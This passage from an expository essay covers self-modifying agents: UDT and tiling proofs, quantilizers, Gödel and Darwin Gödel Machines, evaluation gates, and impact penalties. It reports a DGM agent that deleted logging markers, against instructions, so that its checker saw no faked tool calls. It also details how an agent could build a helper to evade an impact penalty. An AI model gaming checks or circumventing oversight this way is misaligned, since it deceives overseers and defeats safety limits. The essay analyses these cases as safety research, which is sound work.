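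Suppose this agent can edit itself before the predictor examines it. Editing itself into an agent that takes only the opaque box would cause the predictor to put the million in, so causal decision theory recommends the edit. The theory therefore doesn't tile. The edited agent follows a strange hybrid theory, which takes one box only when the predictor examined it after the edit, because the edit can't affect an earlier prediction.

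This is consistent with the theorem about realistic agents, because the environment in Everitt and colleagues' model responds only to the agent's actions, while Newcomb's predictor responds to the agent's policy.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes the single box, since doing so is good news about its contents, but the theory fails in counterfactual mugging, which Nesov described in 2009. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

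Paying now loses $10 and brings in nothing, so both causal and evidential decision theory refuse. Before the flip, though, a policy of paying was worth

½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45,

while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An agent that could edit itself beforehand would make sure that it was going to pay.

The trouble is that the agent updates. Once it has seen heads, it gives tails a probability of zero and ignores the $100. In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent keeps using the probabilities it began with. It asks which response to its present observation it would have wanted to commit to in advance. As a formula, its response to an observation o is

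arg max E(u | my response to o is a), over all available a,

where u is the agent's utility and E is the expectation under its original beliefs. When the coin lands heads, the agent compares "I pay on heads", worth $45, with "I refuse on heads", worth nothing. It hands over the $10, although it knows that it will get nothing for it.

Threats work in the same way. A country may gain by threatening to retaliate if it is attacked, but once the attack has happened, retaliating harms the country itself and no longer deters anything. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory wouldn't retaliate at that point, so they can't make the threat credible without binding themselves in advance. A UDT agent doesn't need to bind itself, because it already follows the policy it would have committed to.

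### The red button and the green button

Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses its response to each observation separately. In 2010 he noticed that it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

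Let q be the probability the agent assigns to pressing green on the other occasion. Pressing green is worth 10q and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q), so red is better whenever q is below 1/3. With q = 0.2, for example, red is worth $4 and green $2. An agent that begins with this belief presses red both times and gets $5. Its belief was correct, and each choice was the best one given the other.

The agent can make this mistake only because it is told which attempt is the second. If the two attempts looked identical, a single response would cover both, and UDT 1.0 would choose green. Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies instead of single responses. It picks "green both times" because that policy is worth $10, more than any other.

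### Three proofs of self-trust

Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts a later self if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify that self. They set out to prove that UDT agents trust themselves in this sense. No such proof can cover every possible world, because in some worlds agents might be punished just for leaving themselves unmodified. They therefore assume that the problem is fair, meaning that success depends on the agent's choices and not on how it is built or how it thinks. Punishing an agent for walking east is fair, since it could walk somewhere else, but punishing it for being written in C++ isn't. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent would choose.

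For UDT 1.1, the argument requires only fairness, which means that policies with the same effective policy always have the same expected utility. Any self-modifying policy then has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues don't find UDT 1.1 a very satisfying solution. A UDT 1.1 agent never has to trust its later decisions because it settles every response in one enormous calculation. A realistic agent can't settle everything in advance.

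UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, which is more promising, but the red button case shows that it can have a good reason to modify itself, since it would gain by making itself press green on the second occasion if it could. The proof for UDT 1.0 therefore also assumes coordination, which means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each response in it must also look at least as good as the actual response. Suppose that a self-modifying action looked strictly better than every ordinary action. By fairness, the effective policy is as good overall as the actual policy, so by coordination its ordinary response looks at least as good as the self-modifying action, which contradicts the supposition.

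That proof is valid, but it assumes most of what one would like to explain. As Demski and colleagues say themselves, the agent trusts itself here only because of an unjustifiable assumption that its decisions are good. Their last theorem makes the agent reason about how it decides. It has five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force it to modify itself again.
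- **Fine-grained fairness.** Modifying oneself is worth the same as only pretending to, given that one will respond in the way the modification would have forced.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent expects at least as much from "whichever later response is best in combination with my present one" as from the best specific combination.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the later response that looks best on its own is also the best in combination.
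- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what it will then do.

Suppose a robot is thinking of rewiring itself today so that it will sacrifice a rook if a certain position comes up tomorrow.

1. By fine-grained fairness, the rewiring is worth as much as pretending to rewire and then making the sacrifice anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action today and a move tomorrow.
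3. By faith in joint argmax, the best combination is worth no more than the best ordinary action today followed by "whichever move is best in combination".
4. By action coordination, the robot can replace this with "whichever move looks best on its own".
5. The robot knows that it will choose its move in this way in any case, so mentioning it adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action today.

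So the rewiring is worth no more than an ordinary action. The robot can trust its future self without working out which move it will make tomorrow, which the proof-based agents couldn't do.

### Knowing how good a move is before finding it

The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that the agent trusts joint argmax. Suppose the robot thinks the rook sacrifice would give it a 0.7 chance of winning. Tomorrow it will play whichever move it rates highest, so it should rate that move at least 0.7. But it hasn't compared the moves yet, and it may doubt that it will compare them well. It might give itself only a 0.6 chance of winning with "whichever move comes out on top". It would then expect to raise its chance of winning by 0.1 by hard-coding the sacrifice today, and the proof fails.

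The assumption excludes this case by requiring the robot to value tomorrow's choice at least as highly as if it already knew the result. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the principle that an agent shouldn't have to foresee its successor's actions. The assumption also rules out only underestimates. A robot that expects a 0.9 chance of winning from a choice that really gives it 0.6 has no wish to rewire itself, so by the definition it trusts itself, although it shouldn't.

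The agent must also hold beliefs about its own expectations, and about expectations inside those expectations. The probabilistic logic of Christiano and his colleagues could represent these beliefs, but no computer can run it. Demski and colleagues expect that future work can greatly loosen the limits on self-modification, though perhaps not remove them completely. An agent that learns from experience can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because at any time it will have seen only some of the consequences.

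*Tiling Without Omniscience* shows that if an agent underestimates the value of its best future choice by at most ε, then it prefers self-modification by at most ε. The proof uses this bound only once and its other steps are equalities, so the error doesn't grow. If the assumptions about action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure also fail slightly, the errors add up.

This result is compatible with the exponential losses that Tětek and colleagues found. They also get a limit of ε when they measure the loss from the first choice, and they find exponential growth when they measure it later.

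The note then considers an agent that repeatedly makes the same kinds of choices, and gives conditions under which its average error shrinks to zero. Each combination of choices must have a stable average reward, and the agent's estimates must converge to it. In the version with the fewest assumptions about the environment, the agent also commits to trying every combination infinitely often, though less and less frequently. Fairness keeps this exploration relatively safe, because the agent can learn what a modification is worth by behaving as it would afterwards, without irreversibly changing itself.

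An agent whose average error shrinks can still occasionally make a large error, and one of those might lead to a permanent modification. An agent that decides only once has no average to rely on. The commitment to explore is also an assumption, and Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent might prefer to abandon that commitment.

### A bad set of original beliefs

UDT has a further problem when the agent's computing power is limited. It evaluates policies using the agent's original beliefs, which may be terrible. A logical inductor starts with more or less arbitrary probabilities, which become sensible only after it has thought for a long time. The commitments it would have made before doing any thinking are therefore a poor guide to how it should act.

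Demski and colleagues look for a solution in a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, and lets the agent watch a few flips before the one that counts. The result depends on how Omega makes its prediction.

If Omega considers what the agent would do after seeing these particular flips, a UDT agent should use them to estimate the coin's bias. If the estimated probability of heads is h, paying has an expected value of 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars, so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11. Omega might instead average over all the flips the agent could have seen, and give out the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall probability of paying. Then the flips the agent actually saw make no difference, and a UDT agent always pays.

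So UDT already acts on new information unless it has a reason not to. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, so that it could escape its bad early beliefs. It isn't yet clear how to do this, partly because it's hard to say what an agent has observed when it has only thought for longer. The obvious candidate is its complete list of current beliefs, but a sentence stating the whole list is far longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a probability to. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that can handle such sentences, but this solves only part of the problem.

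Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (January 2026) describes a sequel called *Communication & Trust*. The sequel drops the special class of self-modifying actions that always work and has the agent assign every action some chance of disrupting its own computation, which is closer to the situation of a rover among rocks. Demski writes in his *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) that the idea grew out of Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of a UDT agent might communicate with each other, and that his own first proof sketch was incorrect.

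Abram Demski has since put less effort into perfecting decision theory. His profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, outlines a model in which agents do update on what they learn. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another progress in AI, and the problem is to determine when the first should trust the second.

### An agent that holds back on purpose

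Some designs for safe agents do not maximize expected utility. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in its place. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, say the top 1%. It doesn't simply take the best-ranked action because the utility function is probably an imperfect version of what people want, and the highest-scoring actions are likely to exploit its flaws.

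A quantilizer's available actions can include turning itself into a maximizer. By the quantilizer's own utility function, a maximizer would do better, so this action may well rank in the top 1%. If the action has a probability of one in a million in the base distribution, picking from the top 1% multiplies that by up to 100, to as much as one in 10,000. The risk is small for a single decision, but it accumulates because a maximizer has no reason to change back. At that rate, the chance that the quantilizer has become a maximizer after 10,000 such decisions is about 63%.

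A designer could remove this action from the distribution, but in a broad action space many other actions have nearly the same effect, such as building a separate maximizer or persuading someone else to build one. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research partners, Demski argues that designers should care about this even if they don't intend to let a system modify itself. If the system would remove a safeguard given the chance, they are in effect fighting it and must make sure it never gets that chance.

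Demski still considers this kind of soft optimization a critical safety tool, and thinks that infra-Bayesianism may show how to make it tile. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and it judges each option by the worst of them. If a quantilizer treated its utility function as least reliable for the highest-scoring actions, a maximizer would look like a bad successor in the worst case, and the quantilizer would have a reason of its own to remain a quantilizer. Demski presents this as a research direction and doesn't give a theorem.

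## Coding agents that edit their own program

The agents in those theorems are idealisations, but programs that rewrite their own code now exist. Several are named after the Gödel machine, a design that Schmidhuber (2003) worked out mathematically in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, whereas the existing programs rely mostly on tests.

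### Rewriting only after a proof

A Gödel machine's initial software has two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the cost of each computation, whatever is known about the environment, and the initial software itself. The machine then works as follows:

1. It generates a program, *switchprog*, that would rewrite some or all of its software.
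2. It looks for a proof that running *switchprog* now gives higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is.
3. If it finds one, it runs *switchprog*. The rewrite can replace anything, including the proof searcher.

Utility here is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. Suppose one rewrite would add 5 to it, but a little more searching would find another that adds 8. Leaving the software alone includes continuing the search, so that option adds nearly 8, and the machine can't prove that the first rewrite is better. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and its initial search method.

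The machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove is an improvement. By Gödel's theorem, such improvements can exist even if the machine has unlimited computing power. A rewrite that relies on a new proof searcher may also run into the Löbian obstacle. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this because he thinks humans can't do much either when no proof exists, but people often adopt unproved improvements by trying them out.

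Proving that a change will improve a coding agent is even harder in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a test-running tool to an agent built on a language model. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another, even if adding it seems like an obvious improvement. The result depends on how the model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to derive it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), implementing the Gödel machine was not feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the Darwin Gödel Machine then relaxed the requirement of proof.

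### Testing each new version

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), each agent consists of a language model and a Python program around it, the scaffold, which contains its prompts, tools and working procedure. The DGM starts with one simple agent that can run shell commands and view or overwrite files. It then repeats these steps 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from its archive of agents. An agent's chance rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
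2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The DGM tests the child on ten coding tasks and, if it does well, on larger sets.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the DGM discards it.

The agents can edit only the scaffold. The language model, the tests, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stay fixed.

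The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in a run that took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace specific text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

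Some of these gains carried over to other models. The SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used in the search, compared with 19.0% for the original scaffold. But the best Polyglot agent beat the original scaffold by little more than one percentage point when Zhang and colleagues gave it either of two other models.

The DGM paper also tests versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of the benchmark on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

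| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made all the edits, improvements to later agents could not improve the editing, but the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Self-improvement in the strict sense accounts for the other 11 points of the full system's 30-point gain. The archive made a larger difference. Only about half of the child agents could still edit code properly. The line of agents leading to the best one twice fell below a parent's score, so a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have abandoned that line.

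### A perfect score and an unsolved problem

When its input gets very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes writes out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this fault with the DGM.

To help detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code put markers in the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers also appeared in text written by the model, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2, first for producing no imitations and then for using tools in every call to the model.

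One agent reached 1.67 legitimately, after its lineage had tried several fixes, including deleting invented tool results from the model's text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. One of them removed the markers from the logging code, despite an instruction not to change them. The checker needed those markers to detect imitations, so it reported none, even though the model still invented tool calls.

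Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents during self-editing because this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. This didn't prevent the cheating, because the checker relied on a log produced by code that the agents could change. The DGM does keep a record of every modification, so a person can look up how an agent got its score.

### Letting agents change more of the process

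*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), a successor to the DGM, therefore chooses parents by the pooled success rate of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 10 of 40, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 30 of 40. A's own score is higher, but its pooled rate is 0.32 (16/50) and B's is 0.68 (34/50), so the HGM favours B. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under reasonable assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the HGM has to estimate that value from the descendants it has already produced and tested.

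Hyperagents, another successor, lets an agent revise its instruction for proposing children. An accepted child inherits the revised instruction and can use it to produce its own children, as *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) describes. The method of improvement can therefore change between generations, but the standard of evaluation stays fixed.

Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine changes the evaluators too. It divides the search into periods, and a single evaluator grades the agents throughout each one. During the period, the system also tests rival evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known answers or human judgments. A rival replaces the current evaluator at the end of the period only if it does better on this set, and the system then erases all scores that depended on the old evaluator. The agents can change everything except the code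 that runs the search and computes the scores.

On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of tasks the search had never used. An HGM-style search with fixed evaluators reached 75.0%, and the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 68.8% at the same low reasoning effort. In another experiment, the evaluators reviewed scientific papers and were too lenient towards AI-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that a since-replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with human and AI work.

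The fixed examples are needed because the agents and evaluators could otherwise drift together. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) makes the general point that a learning system can use feedback to correct its behaviour but can't correct the feedback in the same way.

### Improvement without test scores

All these systems run their new agents on many tasks to decide which ones to develop further. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, a November paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote, leave this step out. Their system, ELITE, works like this:

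1. It reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements.
2. It implements each one separately, producing seven children of the same parent.
3. A first check discards children that don't compile, don't load properly or have changed forbidden files.
4. The language model compares the remaining children's code and writes a new agent that combines compatible features.
5. A second check tries out the new agent's basic operation. If the agent fails, ELITE keeps the parent.

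In one case, the combined agent had a shell tool that reported failed commands, like one child's, and could read very long output, like another's. As in the DGM, only the scaffold can be edited, and ELITE's instructions forbid changes to the tests, the evaluation code and the improvement procedure.

Ren and colleagues ran ELITE for ten generations and compared it with the DGM and the HGM. All three started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are averages over three runs.

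| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task tests in search | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 |

The first column favours the DGM and the HGM, because their searches used the same 60 tasks as the final test. None of the searches used the other two benchmarks, and only ELITE improved much on them. These subsets have 50 tasks each, so one task is worth two points and the DGM's small losses mean little. With a weaker starting agent and a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind on SWE-bench Pro, scoring 45.6% against the DGM's 50.0%, but again did best on the other two.

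ELITE still depends on its two checks. Without them, its average score over the three benchmarks was 52.0%, below the initial agent's 62.7%. The checks also don't show whether an agent has become more capable. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, ELITE accepted five new agents, and the score on SWE-bench Pro fell after two of them. The researchers found these drops, and ELITE's overall improvement, only by testing the agents afterwards.

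### A modification that no gate can judge

Each of these systems has some procedure for accepting or rejecting modifications. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, call such a procedure a gate and ask what it could guarantee. A gate V takes the current program p and a proposed replacement q, always finishes, and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. J(p) is a measure of how good p really is, which no program may be able to compute. The gate is

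- sound if it accepts only real improvements, so that V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p);
- complete if it accepts every real improvement, so that J(q) > J(p) implies V(p, q) = 1.

No gate can be both for all programs, even when J is very simple. Let J be 1 for a program that outputs 1 when given the input 0, and let it be 0 for a program that outputs anything else or runs forever. Let p be a program that outputs 0. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program q that contains its own code, runs the gate on p and q, and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

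- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate isn't sound.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the gate isn't complete.

Randomising the gate's verdicts would not solve the problem, although a reflective oracle handles a similar program by answering at random. If a randomised gate were wrong at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could work through all its possible coin tosses and take the majority verdict. That verdict would always be right, but no program can judge every proposal correctly. Hiding the gate's code would make q harder for an attacker to write, but q would still exist. Searching a list of proposals for one improvement, instead of judging every proposal, does not help either. Moser and colleagues prove that a search that always finishes cannot be both sound and certain to find an improvement whenever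 the list contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list.

They acknowledge that their result about gates is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what programs compute. Their result is also a worst-case one, so it doesn't rule out useful gates for restricted kinds of program. It doesn't apply to gates that consult a person.

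A gate is trivially sound if it rejects everything and trivially complete if it accepts everything. The Gödel machine's gate is sound if its axioms are true, but it misses infinitely many improvements. To show that program q is better than program p, it may have to prove that p runs forever, and no proof system can prove every true statement of that kind.

### Scores that rise as performance falls

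Benchmarks avoid the impossibility by setting a time limit. A gate that runs a finite number of candidates for at most T steps each can always correctly compare the scores they get within that limit. This holds even for the program q, which runs the gate inside itself. Doing so takes more than T steps, so q times out and scores 0.

But the gate is now accurate for a different quantity, the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of modifications that each raise this score and lower the true score. For example, a program might solve all ten of its tasks, but always slightly too slowly. Each modification then makes it fast enough on one task and wrong on another.

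| Modifications | Solved in time | Solved at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five modifications, and the program then solves half as many tasks as before. This drift can happen without self-reference or cheating. Retesting the program with a longer time limit would expose it, so Moser and colleagues recommend doing this from time to time. It is an open question how fast the drift can grow if the process that proposes modifications adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

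The example shows only that drift is possible. Ren and colleagues found a milder effect. The DGM gained almost 27 points on the tasks it was tested on and essentially nothing elsewhere, so the proxy improved without the wider ability it stands for. This isn't clear evidence that the ability got worse.

### What a test leaves open about later modifications

Testing lets a system adopt changes whose benefits nobody can derive from axioms. The DGM could try its text-replacement tool, whereas a Gödel machine could not have added the tool without a proof about how a particular language model would use it.

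A proof of the Gödel machine's kind covers more than a test score does, because the machine's utility function extends over the rest of its life and the proof therefore takes later rewrites into account. A test score is evidence about one agent on some tasks at one time, and doesn't cover the modifications the agent will make later. Even the HGM's pooled rate covers only descendants that already exist. Tests also can't fully establish how an unfamiliar program will behave outside them.

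In the DGM, an outer loop that no agent can edit tests every new child, so the system doesn't have to trust an agent's future modifications in advance. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, count this dependence on outside benchmarks as a limitation of current self-improving systems. People also depend on these benchmarks to notice when a modification has gone wrong. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future agents might be allowed to edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. If agents could also edit the tests, one bad modification could weaken the check on all later ones.

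They also suggest keeping part of the system unmodifiable, so that it can evaluate the rest and halt it. The missing markers show that this part would have to include the records the checker reads as well as the checker itself, because an agent that can't modify the checker can still defeat it by changing those records.

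## A helper built to get around a limit on power

An agent can get around a check that applies only to itself by building something else to do the work, without tampering with the check or its records. The best-studied example involves impact penalties, which designers subtract from an agent's reward to discourage it from changing the world too much or gaining too much power.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot with a faulty reward function. Its designers can correct the function once they see a mistake, but by then the robot may have broken expensive equipment. They also can't list in advance everything the robot should leave alone, so they want a general penalty that makes it cautious even about things they forgot to mention.

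### Paying for a change in ability

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), relies on the fact that very different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that needs the machine. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it what that is.

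The designers supply the main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could expect from auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued only that function, as well as possible. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing for one step. The penalty for an action is

penalty(s, a) = the sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

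and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

The scale can be the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which is the agent's total ability if it does nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 to the robot if it waits, and breaking a machine would reduce the first to 7. The penalty before scaling is 3 and the scale is 16, so with λ = 0.67 the robot loses about 0.13 of reward. It would lose the same amount for raising the first goal from 10 to 13. Gains count because an agent that becomes much better at pursuing almost any goal has probably gained power.

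Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary functions. A version that planned several steps ahead got the best outcome in all five, while an ordinary reward maximizer did so in only two. Five random functions were enough to prevent side effects. Turner later reported that in SafeLife, a more complex game, agents trained with the penalty often did about 50% better at the original task than agents trained without it.

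### Compared with what?

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate two choices that go into any such penalty. One is the baseline, the state with which the penalty compares the present. The other is the measure of how far the present has moved from that baseline. They consider three baselines:

- **The starting state.** The agent pays for any difference from the way things were at the start, even if it didn't cause the difference. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent takes it off the belt so that the person can't eat it.
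- **Never having acted.** The agent pays for differences from the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing throughout. An agent that earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt then has a reason to put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without it.
- **Not acting at this step.** The agent pays for differences from the world as it would be if it had done nothing instead of its latest action. It pays for each action once, so it has no reason to undo the rescue. The AUP formula uses this baseline.

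The last baseline can miss delayed effects, because a vase that the agent has just put on a belt is still intact one step later. Both groups of researchers therefore also compare what would happen if the agent did nothing for some time afterwards, which they call an inaction rollout. But doing nothing can also be harmful. If the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, and compared with that, spilling coffee in the car makes no difference.

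Krakovna and colleagues' own measure is relative reachability. If the agent needs N steps to get from state x to state y, the reachability of y from x is γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor, and a state it can never reach has reachability 0. The penalty is the average, over all states y, of

max(reachability of y from the baseline − reachability of y from the present state, 0).

After pushing a box into a corner, the agent can no longer reach any state where the box is elsewhere, so the penalty is larger than for pushing the box to a spot from which the agent can still move it. Because of the max, the agent is penalized for losing options but not for gaining them, while AUP penalizes both.

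Agents using either measure with the third baseline avoided the sushi and vase mistakes and put the box in the better place. But in these worlds the agents could only move around, push things or wait, so they couldn't build anything.

### Two buttons and a second robot

Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) gives the agent that ability. A robot, A, moves one square per turn on a grid and gets a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The single auxiliary function gives 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. The parts of a second robot lie next to A.

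Armstrong does not specify the discount factor, so suppose it is 0.9. A starts eight turns from the red button, so its ability to pursue the auxiliary goal is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Suppose also that the penalty counts only gains in this ability, measured against a baseline of the ability A would have if it had never acted. Nothing else on the grid moves, so the baseline stays at 0.43.

The short route to the blue button takes nine turns but passes beside the red one. From there A could press the red button in one turn, so its ability would be 0.9 and it would be penalized for a gain of 0.47. A long corridor avoids the area but takes 28 turns. If the penalty is heavy, A takes the corridor, and its reward is worth only 0.05 at the start.

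A can do better by building a helper and sending it the short way. If building takes three turns, the helper presses the blue button on turn 12, which is worth 0.28. This plan beats taking the long corridor if building takes fewer than 19 turns. A stays where it started, so its measured ability doesn't change, even when the helper stands next to the red button.

| Situation | Turns to the red button | Ability | Gain over baseline |
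|---|---|---|---|
| A itself stands beside the red button | 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Helper stands there, measuring A's ability | 8 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Helper stands there, measuring the pair's ability | 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

For this to work, A has to give up control of the helper. If the helper obeyed A's orders, A could get the red button pressed at once by shouting "go south", which would raise A's own ability to 0.9. The helper also can't step on the red button itself. If it were about to, A could collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting, and that would count as an ability of A's. The penalty, which was meant to keep A from being *able* to press the red button quickly, now only keeps the helper from actually pressing it.

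Armstrong programs the helper to do nothing until it observes that A isn't pursuing the red button, and then to act freely within the remaining restrictions. The formula calculates A's ability by assuming that A pursues the red button. Under that assumption the helper does nothing, so building it doesn't change the result. In reality, the helper does act, because A never pursues the red button.

### Doing nothing forever

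With the baseline of not acting at this step, the helper needs even fewer restrictions. Its program can be to wait two turns and then do anything. While A builds the helper, A's quickest way to the red button is to walk there, so the penalty stays at zero. Once the helper is running, A never acts again. The actual and baseline states are therefore the same at every step, and A incurs no penalty even if the helper presses the red button.

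Inaction rollouts make this harder. Armstrong shows that a helper can still get around the limit if the rollouts assume a policy that A doesn't actually follow, because the helper can behave well while A follows that policy and stop behaving well when A departs from it. But if the rollouts assume that A does nothing, and A really is doing nothing, the helper can't tell the rollouts from what is actually happening. The comparison then works much like an inaction baseline that starts when A builds the helper.

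In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, Armstrong gives an example in which the helper gains much more power. A has to walk down a very long corridor to reach the blue button. The corridor has alcoves along one side, and any robot that enters one can teleport from then on. The red button can be reached only by teleporting, so A's ability to reach it depends on how far A is from an alcove. A starts two moves from the nearest one. With a heavy penalty, it zigzags down the corridor, staying exactly two moves from an alcove, and the penalty works as intended. But if A can build a helper, the helper goes straight to an alcove and teleports to the blue button while A waits. This is worth doing whenever walking would take at least three turns longer than building the helper.

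A reader asked how A gets a reward when the helper is on the button. Armstrong had assumed that any robot on the button counts, but if A has to be there itself, the helper can suitably cripple A and then carry it there. Turner accepted the example as valid but noted that it implicitly enlarges the action space, since A can now make requests of another robot and program it with any policy. He said the main open challenge in impact measurement is that an agent can make its measured power diverge from its real power.

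### The power of the agent and the power of the pair

Armstrong also states the problem in general terms. Let v(π, ρ) be the auxiliary reward to expect from the present state if A follows policy π and the helper follows policy ρ. The helper's program determines how it responds to A, so write σ(π) for what it does if A follows π. Let b be the baseline value. Then

excess power of A = the maximum over π of v(π, σ(π)), minus b

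excess power of the pair = the maximum over π and ρ of v(π, ρ), minus b.

The pair's power can't be smaller than A's, because the pair can always choose ρ = σ(π). When the helper stands beside the red button, A's excess power is 0 and the pair's is 0.47.

If the penalty is for losing power, limiting A's loss also limits the pair's. The pair has at least as much power as A, so it can't lose more than A does. For example, if A's ability can't fall below 0.43, neither can the pair's.

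This fails for gains in power, because A's excess power can stay at zero while the pair's grows. The only remaining limit is on what the two actually do. The auxiliary reward from A's actual policy can't exceed that from A's best policy, so it can't exceed b by more than A's excess power. The helper can gain any amount of power, provided that it doesn't use that power to increase the auxiliary reward. Armstrong remarks that the opposite results would have been better for low impact.

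AUP penalizes both gains and losses, so the helper has to keep A's ability constant. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in one's pocket but carrying a bank card. Suppose there is only one set of legs on the grid and A gives them to the helper. A can no longer walk to the red button, so its ability would fall from 0.43 to 0. To prevent this, the helper promises to press the button if A ever orders it to, but to take exactly eight turns to do so. A's ability stays at 0.43, and A never gives the order. In the corridor example, the helper can even dismantle A after making a similar promise.

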